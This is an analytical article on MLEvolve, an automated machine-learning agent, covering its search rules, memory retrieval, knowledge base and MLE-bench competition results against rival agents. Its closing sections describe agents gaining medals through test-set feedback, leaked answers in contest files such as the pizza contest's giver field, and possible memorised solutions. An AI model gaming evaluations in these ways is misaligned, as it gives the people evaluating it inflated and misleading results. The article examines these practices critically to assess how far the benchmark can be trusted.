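In the last 30% of a run, MLEvolve's settings guarantee its three best programs a minimum share of the work. MLEvolve uses the elite rule for 80% of its choices in this period, and under that rule it picks the top program 6/11 of the time. The top program therefore receives at least about 44% of all choices, the second about 22% and the third about 15%. These minimums hold however many programs the search has produced, whereas UCT alone guarantees no fixed share to any of them.

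A guaranteed share of attempts does not necessarily lead to better programs. Returning to the top program helps only if it can still be improved and its high score wasn't due to chance. Borrowing from other branches, as MLEvolve did from five for the combined bird-call program, helps only if the language model picks out the parts that matter and combines them well.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a clever search rule improves results. In Du and colleagues' own tests, MLEvolve won fewer medals without Progressive MCGS. But Brilliantov and colleagues tried four simple rules with their own coding agent: always revise the latest program, always revise the best one, use a formula similar to UCT, or start afresh every time. They found no statistically significant difference among them. Their agent could explore the data and run code before submitting a program, while MLEvolve's language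 model mostly writes code for the framework to run, so MLEvolve may depend more on the framework to choose well.

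## What does MLEvolve learn as it works, and what do people still supply?

MLEvolve has a global memory that grows during the run and records why attempts succeeded or failed, information its rewards do not contain. People compiled its knowledge base, a list of suitable models, in advance.

### What the memory holds

Each record contains an attempt's plan, its outcome, an analysis and a feedback signal, according to the MLEvolve paper. The project page lists the contents as the plan, the code, the scores and a tag for success or failure. A record of the switch from focal to asymmetric loss in the bird-call contest would therefore include the planner's plan, the coder's code and the program's score.

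The paper says MLEvolve records each "valid" execution, whereas the project page says it records every attempt. The memory must include at least some failures, because the planner looks up unsuccessful ideas and the Debug Agent looks up old errors.

AutoMLGen already kept the plan, code, score and analysis of every program, along with lists of the best five programs in each branch and the best ten overall. Its language model could therefore see recent or high-scoring programs. MLEvolve also lets the model search past attempts by their content, a feature Du and colleagues did not describe in AutoMLGen.

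MLEvolve needs a way to select records because the full history soon becomes too long to put in every prompt. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in ML-Master 2.0, the successor to ML-Master, during a contest about requests for free pizza. Without compression, the history passed 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### How MLEvolve searches it

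When planning a revision, the language model first writes a rough plan in prose. MLEvolve uses that draft as a search query to retrieve records of similar attempts, both good and bad. The planner then turns the draft into a structured note for the coder.

Searching with the draft makes sense because every record in the memory concerns the same contest. A search for "identify birds in recordings" would match nearly all of them, while a search for "replace the loss function" would match only a few. The drawback is that the language model receives the records after it has drafted an idea. It can use them to drop a bad idea or refine a good one, but they are less likely to lead it to something completely different.

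When a program crashes, the Debug Agent uses the error message to retrieve similar errors that earlier attempts resolved. For instance, if two branches hit the loss-function error from the salt-deposit contest, the Debug Agent could base the second repair on the first.

Both kinds of lookup combine a keyword search with a semantic search. The keyword search works well for exact names such as "ResNet50" or the text of an error message. The semantic search can match "stop the model memorising" with "reduce overfitting" even though the phrases share no words. It uses a small separate model, BGE-base-en-v1.5, to convert each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

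Each search produces its own ranking of the records. Du and colleagues merge them with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{score}(d) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{lex}}(d)}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{vec}}(d)}$$

Here r<sub>lex</sub>(d) is record d's position in the keyword ranking and r<sub>vec</sub>(d) is its position in the semantic ranking. α is the weight of the keyword ranking, and k controls how much an especially high position counts.

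Du and colleagues do not include k or α in their list of settings, so the values in this example are illustrative. Suppose the two rankings have equal weight (α = 0.5). Record A ranks 1st for keywords and 10th for meaning, while record B ranks 3rd in both.

| Record | Keyword position | Semantic position | Score at k = 60 | Score at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.0153 | 0.295 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.250 |

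With k at 60, B wins because it ranks well in both searches. With k at 1, first place in the keyword search counts for so much that A wins despite its poor semantic rank. The winner changes at k = 2.6. The weights can also change the winner. If k is 60 but the keyword ranking has 90% of the weight, A's score rises to 0.0162 and it beats B.

The formula uses positions because the raw scores from the two searches are on different scales. But something always ranks first, even when nothing in the memory is relevant. MLEvolve also has a similarity threshold of 0.7, which presumably excludes such weak matches.

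Much of MLEvolve's reflection on past attempts happens in the Result Parse Agent, which extracts lessons from each program's log. Du and colleagues present it as an advantage that the memory needs no additional language model to reflect on these attempts or summarise them, which is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Planning with memory also takes two stages instead of one.

The stored lessons can also be wrong. If an attempt at a good idea fails because of a bug or an unlucky split of the data, its record would count against that idea for the rest of the run. The planner also receives the new program's own results, so a misleading record need not determine the next plan. On balance the memory seems to help, since MLEvolve won fewer medals without it in a small test by Du and colleagues.

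### The knowledge base

The global memory can't help with the first draft, because MLEvolve hasn't made any attempts yet. Du and colleagues argue that a language model's own knowledge is often insufficient for specialised tasks, which leads to many errors at the start. They therefore compiled a list of models for each type of task, such as image classification or predictions from tables, with brief advice on using them. They drew the advice from open-source code and competition platforms.

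MLEvolve finds the relevant entries by matching keywords in the contest's description. The language model may follow the advice, use part of it or ignore it. In AutoMLGen, a first draft had an 80% chance of receiving advice, and Du and colleagues limited the model recommendations to first drafts so that the agent would still explore on its own.

The knowledge base in the MLEvolve paper covers only models. AutoMLGen also had advice on data preparation and competition tricks, such as test-time augmentation, in which a program averages its predictions for several altered copies of an image. AutoMLGen could use this additional advice later in the search.

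The case for giving advice at the start is fairly strong, because MLEvolve creates at most seven branches and most revisions keep the bulk of the program they start from, so a poor first draft can waste hours. When Du and colleagues added the knowledge base to a plain tree-search agent on MLE-bench Lite, the agent's medal rate rose from 40.9% to 50%. That is a gain of two contests out of 22 in a single run, so chance could account for much of it.

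### Does the advice fit the benchmark too well?

The knowledge base's recommendations may be specific to the benchmark. If so, part of MLEvolve's score would reflect what its developers know about these contests.

The released code gives some support to Du and colleagues' description of the recommendations as general advice for types of problem. The recommendations are kept in one file, which groups pretrained models by category of task, and users can switch the feature off.

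AutoMLGen's draft for the whale-call contest used MuQ, the music network, which also looks like a generic choice. Someone writing advice for that contest would probably have recommended a network trained on animal sounds. But this is weak evidence, because Du and colleagues do not say whether MuQ came from the knowledge base.

Grouping by category doesn't fully answer the objection, though. The 75 contests fall into 15 categories, so advice about a category may apply to only about five contests. The developers also knew which benchmark they were building for. They took AutoMLGen's competition tricks from discussions of machine learning contests, and they do not say they excluded discussions of the contests in MLE-bench. The benchmark forbids agents from looking up solutions online, but a person who has read those solutions can still give an agent the general lessons.

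The knowledge base is probably best seen as an experienced Kaggle competitor's notes. These are legitimate help for an engineering tool, and several rival agents also use outside knowledge, but the notes may be less useful on problems unlike Kaggle's. The two-contest gain doesn't show whether the advice is good in general or only suits the benchmark, because either would raise the score. A better test would use contests that began after the developers finished the knowledge base, or a type of data it doesn't cover.

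### What "self-evolving" means here

Du and colleagues write on the project page that, as its memory grows, the system becomes "increasingly task-aware and self-improving". This is a reasonable description of a single run, in which the programs improve without human intervention and later plans can draw on earlier results. It fits less well with the idea of an agent that keeps learning indefinitely without people, because the backbone model does not change and anything learned could outlast the run only in the programs and records.

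MLEvolve seems to carry very little over from one contest to the next. In the paper, Du and colleagues call the experience in the global memory "task-specific" and contrast their approach with ML-Master 2.0, which transfers knowledge between tasks. The released code starts one contest at a time and saves the results in a new timestamped folder. The setup instructions include no step for loading the memory of an earlier run. So after 12 hours on bird calls, MLEvolve would start on whale calls with the same knowledge base as before and no record of what had worked on the bird calls.

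This helps with testing because MLEvolve's medal rate is an average of three runs. If the second run could read the first run's memory, it would start with 12 hours of experience of the same contest, and the average would no longer measure how well the agent does on its first attempt.

Lasting improvements to MLEvolve have come from its developers, who changed the rewards AutoMLGen had used, added the schedule that narrows the search, and later moved to a newer backbone model.

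People also supply the prompts, which seem to shape the agents' reasoning quite closely. When the planner proposed adding a second neural network, a ResNet50, to the eye-disease program, it called this a "Tier 3 Systemic Paradigm Shift". The developers had very probably given it a scale of changes, from small adjustments to new designs, and told it when to try larger ones. The language model decided to add the ResNet50, but a person had probably instructed it to consider a change on that scale. In the bird-call example, the planner's note includes the heading "KEEP UNCHANGED (must explicitly list)", which reads like part of a form that someone wrote for it to fill in.

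### Carrying experience from one task to the next

ML-Master 2.0 is designed to keep what it learns after a contest ends. Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, organise its memory in three levels, by analogy with the caches in a computer:

- **Experience** is the detailed record of current work, including code, error messages and scores.
- **Knowledge** consists of summaries of completed phases of work. A summary might say that a certain feature made predictions worse, without the pages of output that led to this conclusion.
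- **Wisdom** is advice from completed contests, such as reliable models, methods of preparing data and sensible starting values for settings.

In each phase, the agent proposes a plan with several directions, each with specific suggestions, and tries the suggestions in parallel. A language model then summarises the phase, and the agent removes the detailed records from its working memory. In the pizza contest, this kept the text in use to about 70,000 tokens at most. The agent won a medal during its fourth plan.

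When the whole contest is over, a language model writes a further summary for use in other contests. The agent stores it alongside a numerical representation of the contest's description. At the start of a new contest, it retrieves every summary whose contest is similar enough:

$$\Omega_\tau=\{w_n : \cos(q,h_n)>\delta\}$$

where w<sub>n</sub> is the summary from past contest n, q and h<sub>n</sub> represent the descriptions of the new and past contests, cos measures their similarity, and δ is the threshold. For a contest on diseases of apple leaves, the agent retrieved advice on cropping training images and on using a vision transformer. It then proposed a larger convolutional network, ConvNeXt Large, and its summary of that phase credited the change with most of the improvement.

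These summaries serve the same purpose as MLEvolve's knowledge base, but a language model writes them. To build up a stock quickly, Zhu and colleagues used 407 Kaggle contests, excluding those in MLE-bench. That is a clearer safeguard than any Du and colleagues describe, although similar contests could remain. For example, two MLE-bench contests, on whale calls and on telling dogs from cats, revive earlier contests that could be among the 407.

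ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.4% of the full benchmark's contests. On MLE-bench Lite, it won 16 medals (72.7%), but only 12 (54.5%) without the advice from past contests and 13 without the summaries of completed phases. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but a loss of four medals is reasonable evidence that experience of other contests helps.

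### Training the model itself

MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 both keep what they learn as text that the backbone model reads. *ML-Agent* instead describes an agent whose language model changes with practice. Its developers started with a version of Qwen-2.5 that is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward.

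The developers first fine-tuned the model to propose more varied actions, since it can't learn the value of something it never tries. They then trained it on single decisions, because waiting for a full series of machine learning experiments before every adjustment would be very slow. Finally, they converted different kinds of feedback, such as errors and changes in score, into rewards on one scale.

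MLEvolve uses its rewards only to choose which program to revise next, and they have no use after the run. ML-Agent instead uses rewards to change the model, so what it learns is available in every later task.

After training on nine tasks, ML-Agent performed about as well as agents using much larger commercial models such as GPT-5, while using much less computation. It also did well on tasks it hadn't trained on. People still chose the tasks and designed the rewards.

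The same approach could in principle be combined with MLEvolve, which can call open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Someone could train one of these on machine learning tasks and then use it as the backbone. MLEvolve would still start each contest with an empty memory, but its backbone would have learned from earlier contests.

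## How well does MLEvolve do in machine learning competitions?

Du and colleagues ran MLEvolve three times on each of the 75 Kaggle contests in MLE-bench. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 500 attempts, and used one Nvidia H200 graphics processor, with Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview as the underlying language model. On average, MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of the contests, or about 49 of the 75.

| Complexity | Contests | Medal rate | Medals in an average run |
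|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 80.3% | 17.7 |
| Medium | 38 | 64.0% | 24.3 |
| High | 15 | 46.7% | 7.0 |
| All | 75 | 65.3% | 49.0 |

The medal total barely changed from run to run. The paper gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which measures how much the average would vary if the experiment were repeated. The only medal counts that fit are 48, 49 and 50. MLEvolve won gold in 34.7% of contests, or 26 per run, which was more than half of its medals. Every submission was valid, while earlier agents often failed to produce a valid one. AIDE with o1-preview, for example, produced no valid file in about one in six attempts.

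MLEvolve beat the median human competitor in 76.0% of contests, or 57 of them. In an average run, it won medals in 49 contests, beat the median without winning a medal in eight, and did not beat the median in the other 18. A medal requires a place well above the median, so in most of the contests where MLEvolve won no medal, it was far from winning one.

In some contests, though, the margins are tiny. A silver medal in the eye-disease contest requires a kappa of 0.9196. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rival agent called MARS stayed at 0.9194 for several hours before it passed that threshold.

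Gold medals are a particularly unreliable way to rank agents. *MLE-World* (2026) compared several policies for running experiments on 17 tasks, and one task with a small leaderboard produced 17 of the 31 golds. One policy's gold medal rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but it beat fewer human competitors on average. That average is less sensitive to medal thresholds, but Du and colleagues report it only for smaller sets of contests.

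The standard error also measures only the variation between repeat runs on the same 75 contests. If OpenAI had picked 75 other contests of the same kind, the medal rate could easily have been five or six points higher or lower. This matters less when comparing agents, since they all face the same contests, but it is one reason 65.3% may not be MLEvolve's success rate on Kaggle in general.

### The rivals in the paper

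Du and colleagues compare MLEvolve with the published scores of 11 other agents. The table includes the three closest. Its last column gives each agent's total medals across all three runs, or 225 attempts.

| Agent | Backbone model | Hours | GPU | Medal rate | Gold rate | Medals in 225 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview | 12 | One H200 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 147 |
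| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | One A100 | 63.1% | 25.8% | 142 |
| MARS+ | Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 24 | Two H100s | 62.7% | 33.8% | 141 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | Two RTX 4090s | 56.4% | 19.6% | 127 |

AIBuildAI divides the work among a hierarchy of agents. MARS+ is a version of MARS, which considers the resources experiments need when it plans them. Over 225 attempts, MLEvolve won five more medals than AIBuildAI and six more than MARS+. Both leads are about two and a half times their standard error, so they are probably not luck, but three runs per agent is too few to be confident.

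The lead over ML-Master 2.0 is much clearer, at 20 medals. Fifteen of those came from the medium-complexity contests.

The agents also differ in their models and computing resources, not just their frameworks. For instance, MLEvolve used a newer Gemini model than MARS+, while MARS+ had twice the time and twice as many GPUs.

### The claim to be state of the art

The paper's table leaves out Disarray, which has been on the public leaderboard since February with a score of 77.8%. Disarray combines four language models from three companies and took 24 hours per contest. Du and colleagues had good reason to exclude it, because it is one of the two agents that exploited leaked test answers, but they should have said they were excluding it.

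The table also leaves out a newer entry from Famou-Agent 2.0, an agent that evolves several populations of programs in parallel. A copy of the leaderboard in *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, lists it at 64.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. That is 145 medals against MLEvolve's 147, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both agents won 53 medals in the low-complexity contests and 73 in the medium ones, but MLEvolve won 21 in the high-complexity contests and Famou-Agent 2.0 won 19.

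Chen and colleagues exclude entries that used scores on the hidden test data to guide the search. Their ranking includes Famou-Agent 2.0 and MLEvolve but not Disarray.

Calling MLEvolve "state of the art" was therefore defensible in June if the term meant the highest average among agents whose developers had not admitted to using leaked answers. The claim was out of date by the time Du and colleagues repeated it in October, because Huawei had published a result of 70.2% in August.

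### Half the time, on a much faster machine

Du and colleagues stress that MLEvolve needed only half the standard time, but it ran on an H200 GPU, which has 141 gigabytes of memory against the default A10's 24 and, on Nvidia's specifications, can do about eight times as many calculations per second. At those speeds, 12 hours on an H200 equals about four days on an A10, or four times the standard allowance.

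That is an upper limit, because programs rarely keep a GPU fully busy. In Huawei's records, GPU use in *ScienceFlow* averaged only 27.5% of capacity. A faster GPU also makes little difference in contests that mainly need ordinary processors, as many contests based on tables of data do. MLEvolve had fewer of those processors than the standard machine offers (21 virtual processors instead of 36) and less memory (234 gigabytes instead of 440).

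The claim of efficiency is strongest against MARS+, which had two H100s for 24 hours. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so MLEvolve had about a quarter of the GPU time and still won slightly more medals. The claim is weaker against AIBuildAI, because an A100 has about a third of an H200's peak speed. AIBuildAI's 24 hours on an A100 therefore represent less computation than MLEvolve's 12 hours on an H200.

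PiEvolve won medals in seven more contests with 24 hours than with 12. MLEvolve would probably win more medals with 24 hours too, but Du and colleagues don't report a run of that length.

They also don't report the cost of calling the backbone model, which can vary enormously between agents. In Huawei's records, ScienceFlow's model calls cost an average of about a dollar per contest, counting calls up to the first medal, or the whole run if there was none. Its backbone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, is very cheap. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $38,370, or more than $500 per contest, for one pass through the benchmark by Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the backbone. MLEvolve often makes several calls for a single attempt, so its bill could be substantial, which would matter to prospective users at least as much as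 the number of hours.

### From 61.3% to 65.3%

MLEvolve's February entry won 138 medals in 225 attempts, and its June entry won nine more. The medal count rose by seven in medium-complexity contests and by two in high-complexity contests, and did not change in low-complexity ones.

Agents of this type may have little room left to improve on the low-complexity contests. MLEvolve won 53 of a possible 66 medals there in both February and June, and PiEvolve, Famou-Agent 2.0 and two agents released in August also won 53. ScienceFlow, one of the August agents, never won a medal in four of the 22 contests. In one of those four, which involves making predictions from tables, the best human scores are barely above the median, so an agent can score nearly as well as the winner and still not get a medal.

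MLEvolve's newer language model could account for some or all of this gain. Another agent, Famou-Agent 2.0, won medals in 59.6% of contests with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 64.4% with Gemini-3-Pro-preview. If the rest of the agent stayed the same, the better model added nearly five percentage points, more than MLEvolve's whole improvement. But the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was probably larger than the one from 3 to 3.1, so some of MLEvolve's gain may well have come from its framework.

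The February entry can also be compared with several rivals that used the same language model, Gemini-3-Pro-preview. Given 24 hours, MARS won medals in 56.0% of contests, MARS+ in 62.7% and Famou-Agent 2.0 in 64.4%. MLEvolve won medals in 61.3% in 12 hours, which puts it among the better frameworks but not clearly ahead of them. MARS and Famou-Agent 2.0 differ by more than eight points, so a lot can still depend on the framework and hardware when the language model is the same.

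### Results since June

MLEvolve has since dropped to fourth among the agents that Chen and colleagues ranked in November. These are the top six, with two results for the leader:

| Agent | Backbone model | Hours | GPU | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | One A100 | 76.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | One A100 | 70.7% |
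| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | One A100 | 70.7% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 | Up to two | 70.2% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview | 12 | One H200 | 65.3% |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | One H20-3e | 64.9% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini-3-Pro-preview | 24 | One A800 | 64.4% |

Iris is the only other agent here with a 12-hour limit. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (Fu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which has it run diagnostic experiments as well as revise programs. In a contest on reading old Japanese characters, Iris investigated why its score had stalled and found that its program stopped after 100 detections per image, too few for a crowded page. Removing that cap raised its result from bronze to silver without retraining.

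Iris won 146 medals in 225 attempts, one fewer than MLEvolve, so the two agents are practically equal. Iris won gold more often (39.1% against 34.7%) and used a GPU with much less computing power, the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls. Fu and colleagues call Iris's medal rate the highest among the systems they compared, but they did not include MLEvolve.

ScienceFlow saves complete copies of its working folder as it goes, so it can return to an earlier state and try another direction. Its lead over MLEvolve comes entirely from the medium-complexity contests, where it won 85 medals to MLEvolve's 73. The two tied in the low-complexity contests, and MLEvolve won one more medal in the high-complexity ones.

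Much of that lead may be due to the longer time limit. ScienceFlow won at least one medal in 54 contests, but in five of them its first medal came after more than 12 hours on average. Without those five, it would have had medals in 49 contests, the same number as MLEvolve in an average run. The second GPU also helped. Huawei estimates that ScienceFlow would have reached 63.6% with one GPU per contest. That estimate is probably too low, because it seems to count every contest in which the agent used two GPUs as a failure, even though one might have been enough for some of them.

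Pro² Agent, from Google and Johns Hopkins University, won 53 medals, a result that is harder to explain by differences in models or computation. Its supervising agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same family as MLEvolve's backbone, while the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash writes and reviews the code. It ran for 24 hours on an A100, which provides less peak computation than the 12 hours MLEvolve had on an H200. Before it starts improving a program, Pro² Agent lists the problems most likely to hold back performance and searches for known remedies, which it then tests one change at a time.

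Chen and colleagues ran the new agent on the full benchmark only once at each time limit, so chance may have helped it a little. But MLEvolve's three runs varied by only two medals, so the new agent's four-medal lead is unlikely to be luck alone. In 24 hours it beat the median in 63 contests, six more than MLEvolve, but won only 18 golds to MLEvolve's 26. Doubling the new agent's time to 48 hours added four medals.

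AIBuildAI-2, which uses a knowledge base that it keeps updating, matched that 24-hour result. Chen and colleagues caution that the systems in their ranking used different language models, hardware and time limits, so it provides "system-level context rather than a controlled comparison".

Praxist, an agent from the company Sapient Intelligence, won medals in 80.0% of the contests, which is higher than any of the figures above. Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on the same machines, and it won medals in 73.3%. Praxist's figure isn't comparable with MLEvolve's, because for each contest Li and colleagues report the attempt that scored highest in the official grading, after excluding any that failed their integrity checks.

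Brilliantov and colleagues call this "oracle selection", as opposed to "self-selection", in which an agent submits the program with the best validation score. Picking a winner after seeing the test scores can only improve the result. Praxist could also run up to eight experiments at a time, each on its own H100, and had 24 hours for most contests and 36 for the rest. Li and colleagues decline to compare their results with the public leaderboard. Still, the Claude Code result suggests that a general-purpose agent with a strong enough language model might now do as well as specialised frameworks.

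MLEvolve wins medals in, on average, between 17 and 18 of the 22 low-complexity contests. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports a newer result for a different agent with a similar name, MLEvolver, which won medals in 16 of the 22 (72.7%).

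## How far can the competition scores be trusted?

A medal on MLE-bench is evidence of good engineering only if the agent found its program without help from the test answers. Developers run the benchmark on their own computers and have access to the answers and the grading code, so readers must partly trust them not to use the answers to help the agent.

### Why the answers must stay hidden

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that would each be right 80% of the time in the long run, and scores them all on the same 400 examples. Luck will push some scores above 80% and others below. The standard error of each score is two percentage points:

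$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

If the programs make their mistakes independently, the best of the 100 will score about 85% by chance and fall back to 80% on new examples. Programs from the same search tend to fail on the same examples, so the real gap is smaller, but it grows with the number of attempts.

The agent keeps those five lucky points if the 400 examples are the test data, but loses them if they are validation data, because the final grading then uses other examples. Grading programs on the test data, called test-set feedback, also lets the agent repeatedly revise the lucky program and keep the luckiest revision, which gradually fits its work to the answer key.

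Grades can help even when no program is revised. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate in AIDE doubled, from 16.9% to 34.1%, when they gave it eight attempts at each contest and counted the best one. Some of the eight programs were probably better than others, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but an engineer without the test answers could not have known which one to submit.

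### LoongFlow and Disarray

The dispute over test-set feedback began on the benchmark's GitHub pages in February, when hundredwz (2026) submitted an entry for LoongFlow, an agent from Baidu, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. The user AtrixTang read the published code and objected that LoongFlow graded every new program against the test answers, then used the grade to decide which programs to develop further. AtrixTang called this "fundamentally equivalent to training on the test set" and asked for a separate leaderboard.

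AtrixTang also argued that the practice makes overfitting impossible, which isn't quite right. The agent can still overfit, but the overfitting doesn't show in its score because it is to the same answers that decide its medal.

Another user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check the many entries whose code was private. A maintainer, Joe Needham, replied that developers don't have to publish their code, though the leaderboard shows whether they have. Needham accepted the entry on 20 February. The maintainers then added a warning about leakage and later moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a table of additional submissions. Disarray's developers had themselves reported using test-set feedback, but their code is private, so outsiders can't tell how the agent used the feedback.

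Orze, a later entrant, won medals in 20 of the 22 low-complexity contests, the same score as Disarray. Its developers said that the match was a coincidence and that they had chosen their submissions by cross-validation alone.

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much test scores help an agent. They ran several agents, all using DeepSeek-R1, on the low-complexity contests and compared ordinary runs with runs that used test scores both to guide the search and to pick the final program. Test scores raised the medal rate by 9.4 percentage points for an agent using Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for one using evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy agents. These figures can't simply be subtracted from LoongFlow's or Disarray's score, because the agents and the mix of contests differ. But MLEvolve's lead over its closest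 rivals in its own paper is less than three points, so even a weak form of test-set feedback could change the ranking.

### An audit of the other entries

After the separation, another GitHub user went through the published code and reports for every entry they could find. The user alleged that at least two agents still on the main leaderboard, Famou-Agent and Leeroo, also used test-set information.

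According to the audit, Famou-Agent's repository contained only one program for evaluating candidates on MLE-bench, and it called the official grader. It then ranked each candidate by

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}+b$$

where s is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and b is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term is always between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a bronze medal would always outrank one without a medal.

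Famou-Agent's developers said it used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The user replied that nothing in the repository's history supported this, and that its contents had disappeared on 15 March, after people raised concerns about test-set feedback.

This is a serious allegation, but the published code may differ from what the developers ran. The file was in a folder of examples, apparently for a single contest on detecting insults, so the developers may have used another evaluator for the full benchmark. They could settle the question by publishing the evaluator they used. If the allegation is true, Famou-Agent 2.0's near tie with MLEvolve makes MLEvolve look weaker than it is.

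Leeroo's case is clearer because its developers describe the practice in their paper. The agent stops as soon as the grader reports any medal, so it can't lose that medal by later switching to a program that looks better on validation data. In Du and colleagues' comparison, Leeroo's rates of valid submissions, above-median results and medals are all 50.7%. Identical rates would be unlikely in ordinary runs, where some valid submissions miss a medal, but they would make sense if the developers had submitted only medal-winning runs.

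Of the 28 entries the user counted on the main leaderboard, 15 had a complete public implementation, eight had published only part of their work and five had published nothing. The maintainers had therefore moved two teams that were open about their methods to a separate table, while assuming that the most secretive teams had followed the rules. The user proposed returning to a single table with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

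Those columns would be useful, but there are still good reasons for a separate table. An engineer can build better models with a faster GPU, but no engineer has the answers to the cases a model will be used on. The user's stronger point is that the maintainers can't enforce the separation consistently without seeing everyone's code.

The audit found no test-set feedback in MLEvolve. It covered the February entry, so it doesn't strictly rule out such feedback in the 65.3% result from June, but the paper gives no reason to suspect a change. According to Du and colleagues, the framework takes each score from the output of the candidate program, which doesn't have the test answers.

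### Faults in the contests themselves

An agent can also get hold of test answers without calling the grader, because some of the contests' own files contain them. The benchmark's maintainers list these and several other faults:

| Contest | Fault |
|---|---|
| hubmap-kidney-segmentation | Files supplied with the test images make a near-perfect score trivial |
| smartphone-decimeter-2022 | Log files in the test data make a perfect score trivial |
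| multi-modal-gesture-recognition | Files in the test data contain the labels |
| random-acts-of-pizza | A field naming the person who gave the pizza reveals the outcome |
| tensorflow-speech-recognition-challenge | The test set has the wrong range of labels, and the same speakers can appear in training and test data |
| Two tabular-playground-series contests and jigsaw-toxic-comment-classification-challenge | The top score is barely above the median |

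The first four are leaks, and they make up 5.3% of the benchmark. That is more than twice MLEvolve's lead over AIBuildAI, so a ranking could change if one agent exploited the leaks and another did not. The leaks matter less to MLEvolve's overall score. Even if it used leaked answers to win all four medals, it would still have won medals in about 45 of the other 71 competitions, or 63%.

An agent can exploit a leak unintentionally. In the pizza contest, the task is to predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and a program that feeds every available field to its model will include the giver's name, which leaks the outcome. MLEvolve's Data Leakage Agent might not flag this, since it looks for leaks between training and validation data. The field improves predictions on both, so the validation score would look normal.

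Du and colleagues report MLEvolve's scores on the pizza contest with four backbone models. The scores are AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a program ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Backbone model | AUC on random-acts-of-pizza |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview | 0.699 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.778 |
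| GPT-5.5 | 0.789 |

If the maintainers are right that the leaked field allows perfect prediction, none of these runs exploited it. The evidence for this is strongest for Gemini, the backbone behind the 65.3% result. But the field's full name, giver_username_if_known, suggests that it may be empty for some successful requests. If it named a giver for 30% of them, a program with an AUC of 0.70 could use it to reach about 0.79, because it would rank that 30% perfectly and the rest as before. So the higher scores don't rule out partial use of the leak. These scores also don't show what MLEvolve did in the other three leaky contests.

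Crowded leaderboards cause the opposite problem, because a good program can miss a medal by a trivial margin. All three crowded contests are in the low-complexity group.

Some test sets are also very small. Chan and colleagues had only eight labelled images for the kidney contest and set aside three for testing. For the bird-call contest, they set aside a fifth of the 322 labelled recordings, so the medal depends on about 64 recordings.

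The maintainers have postponed the fixes to avoid invalidating existing results. They plan to release the fixes together as a second version of the benchmark, with a leaderboard column to distinguish the two versions. Researchers still seem to be using the first version. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, from November 2026, reports results on 22 low-complexity contests, the number in the first version, although the maintainers have said that the pizza contest should be removed.

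### Solutions the language model may already know

All 75 contests and many of their winning solutions were public before Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview, the backbone model, was trained. Its training data may include them, a problem known as contamination. Memorized answers would be the more blatant form, and the benchmark's rules forbid an agent from writing predictions from memory. Use of memorized information about which type of network won a contest is much harder to detect.

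Chan and colleagues tested for this in 2024 with GPT-4o. They measured its base model's familiarity with each contest as the average probability it gave to each successive word or word fragment in the contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has seen in training. The researchers found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

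The researchers then rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide their origin, removing each contest's name, mentions of Kaggle and inessential text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of the disguised contests and 8.5% of the originals. They also compared medal-winning code with popular public notebooks and found no plagiarism.

These results were reassuring about GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence about MLEvolve's backbone model. GPT-4o won medals in fewer than one contest in ten, so it may have been too weak to turn a partly remembered strategy into a working program. A stronger model could make much better use of the same memory. The disguise was also thin, since a model that knows the eye-disease contest could probably recognise a folder of retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 under any name.

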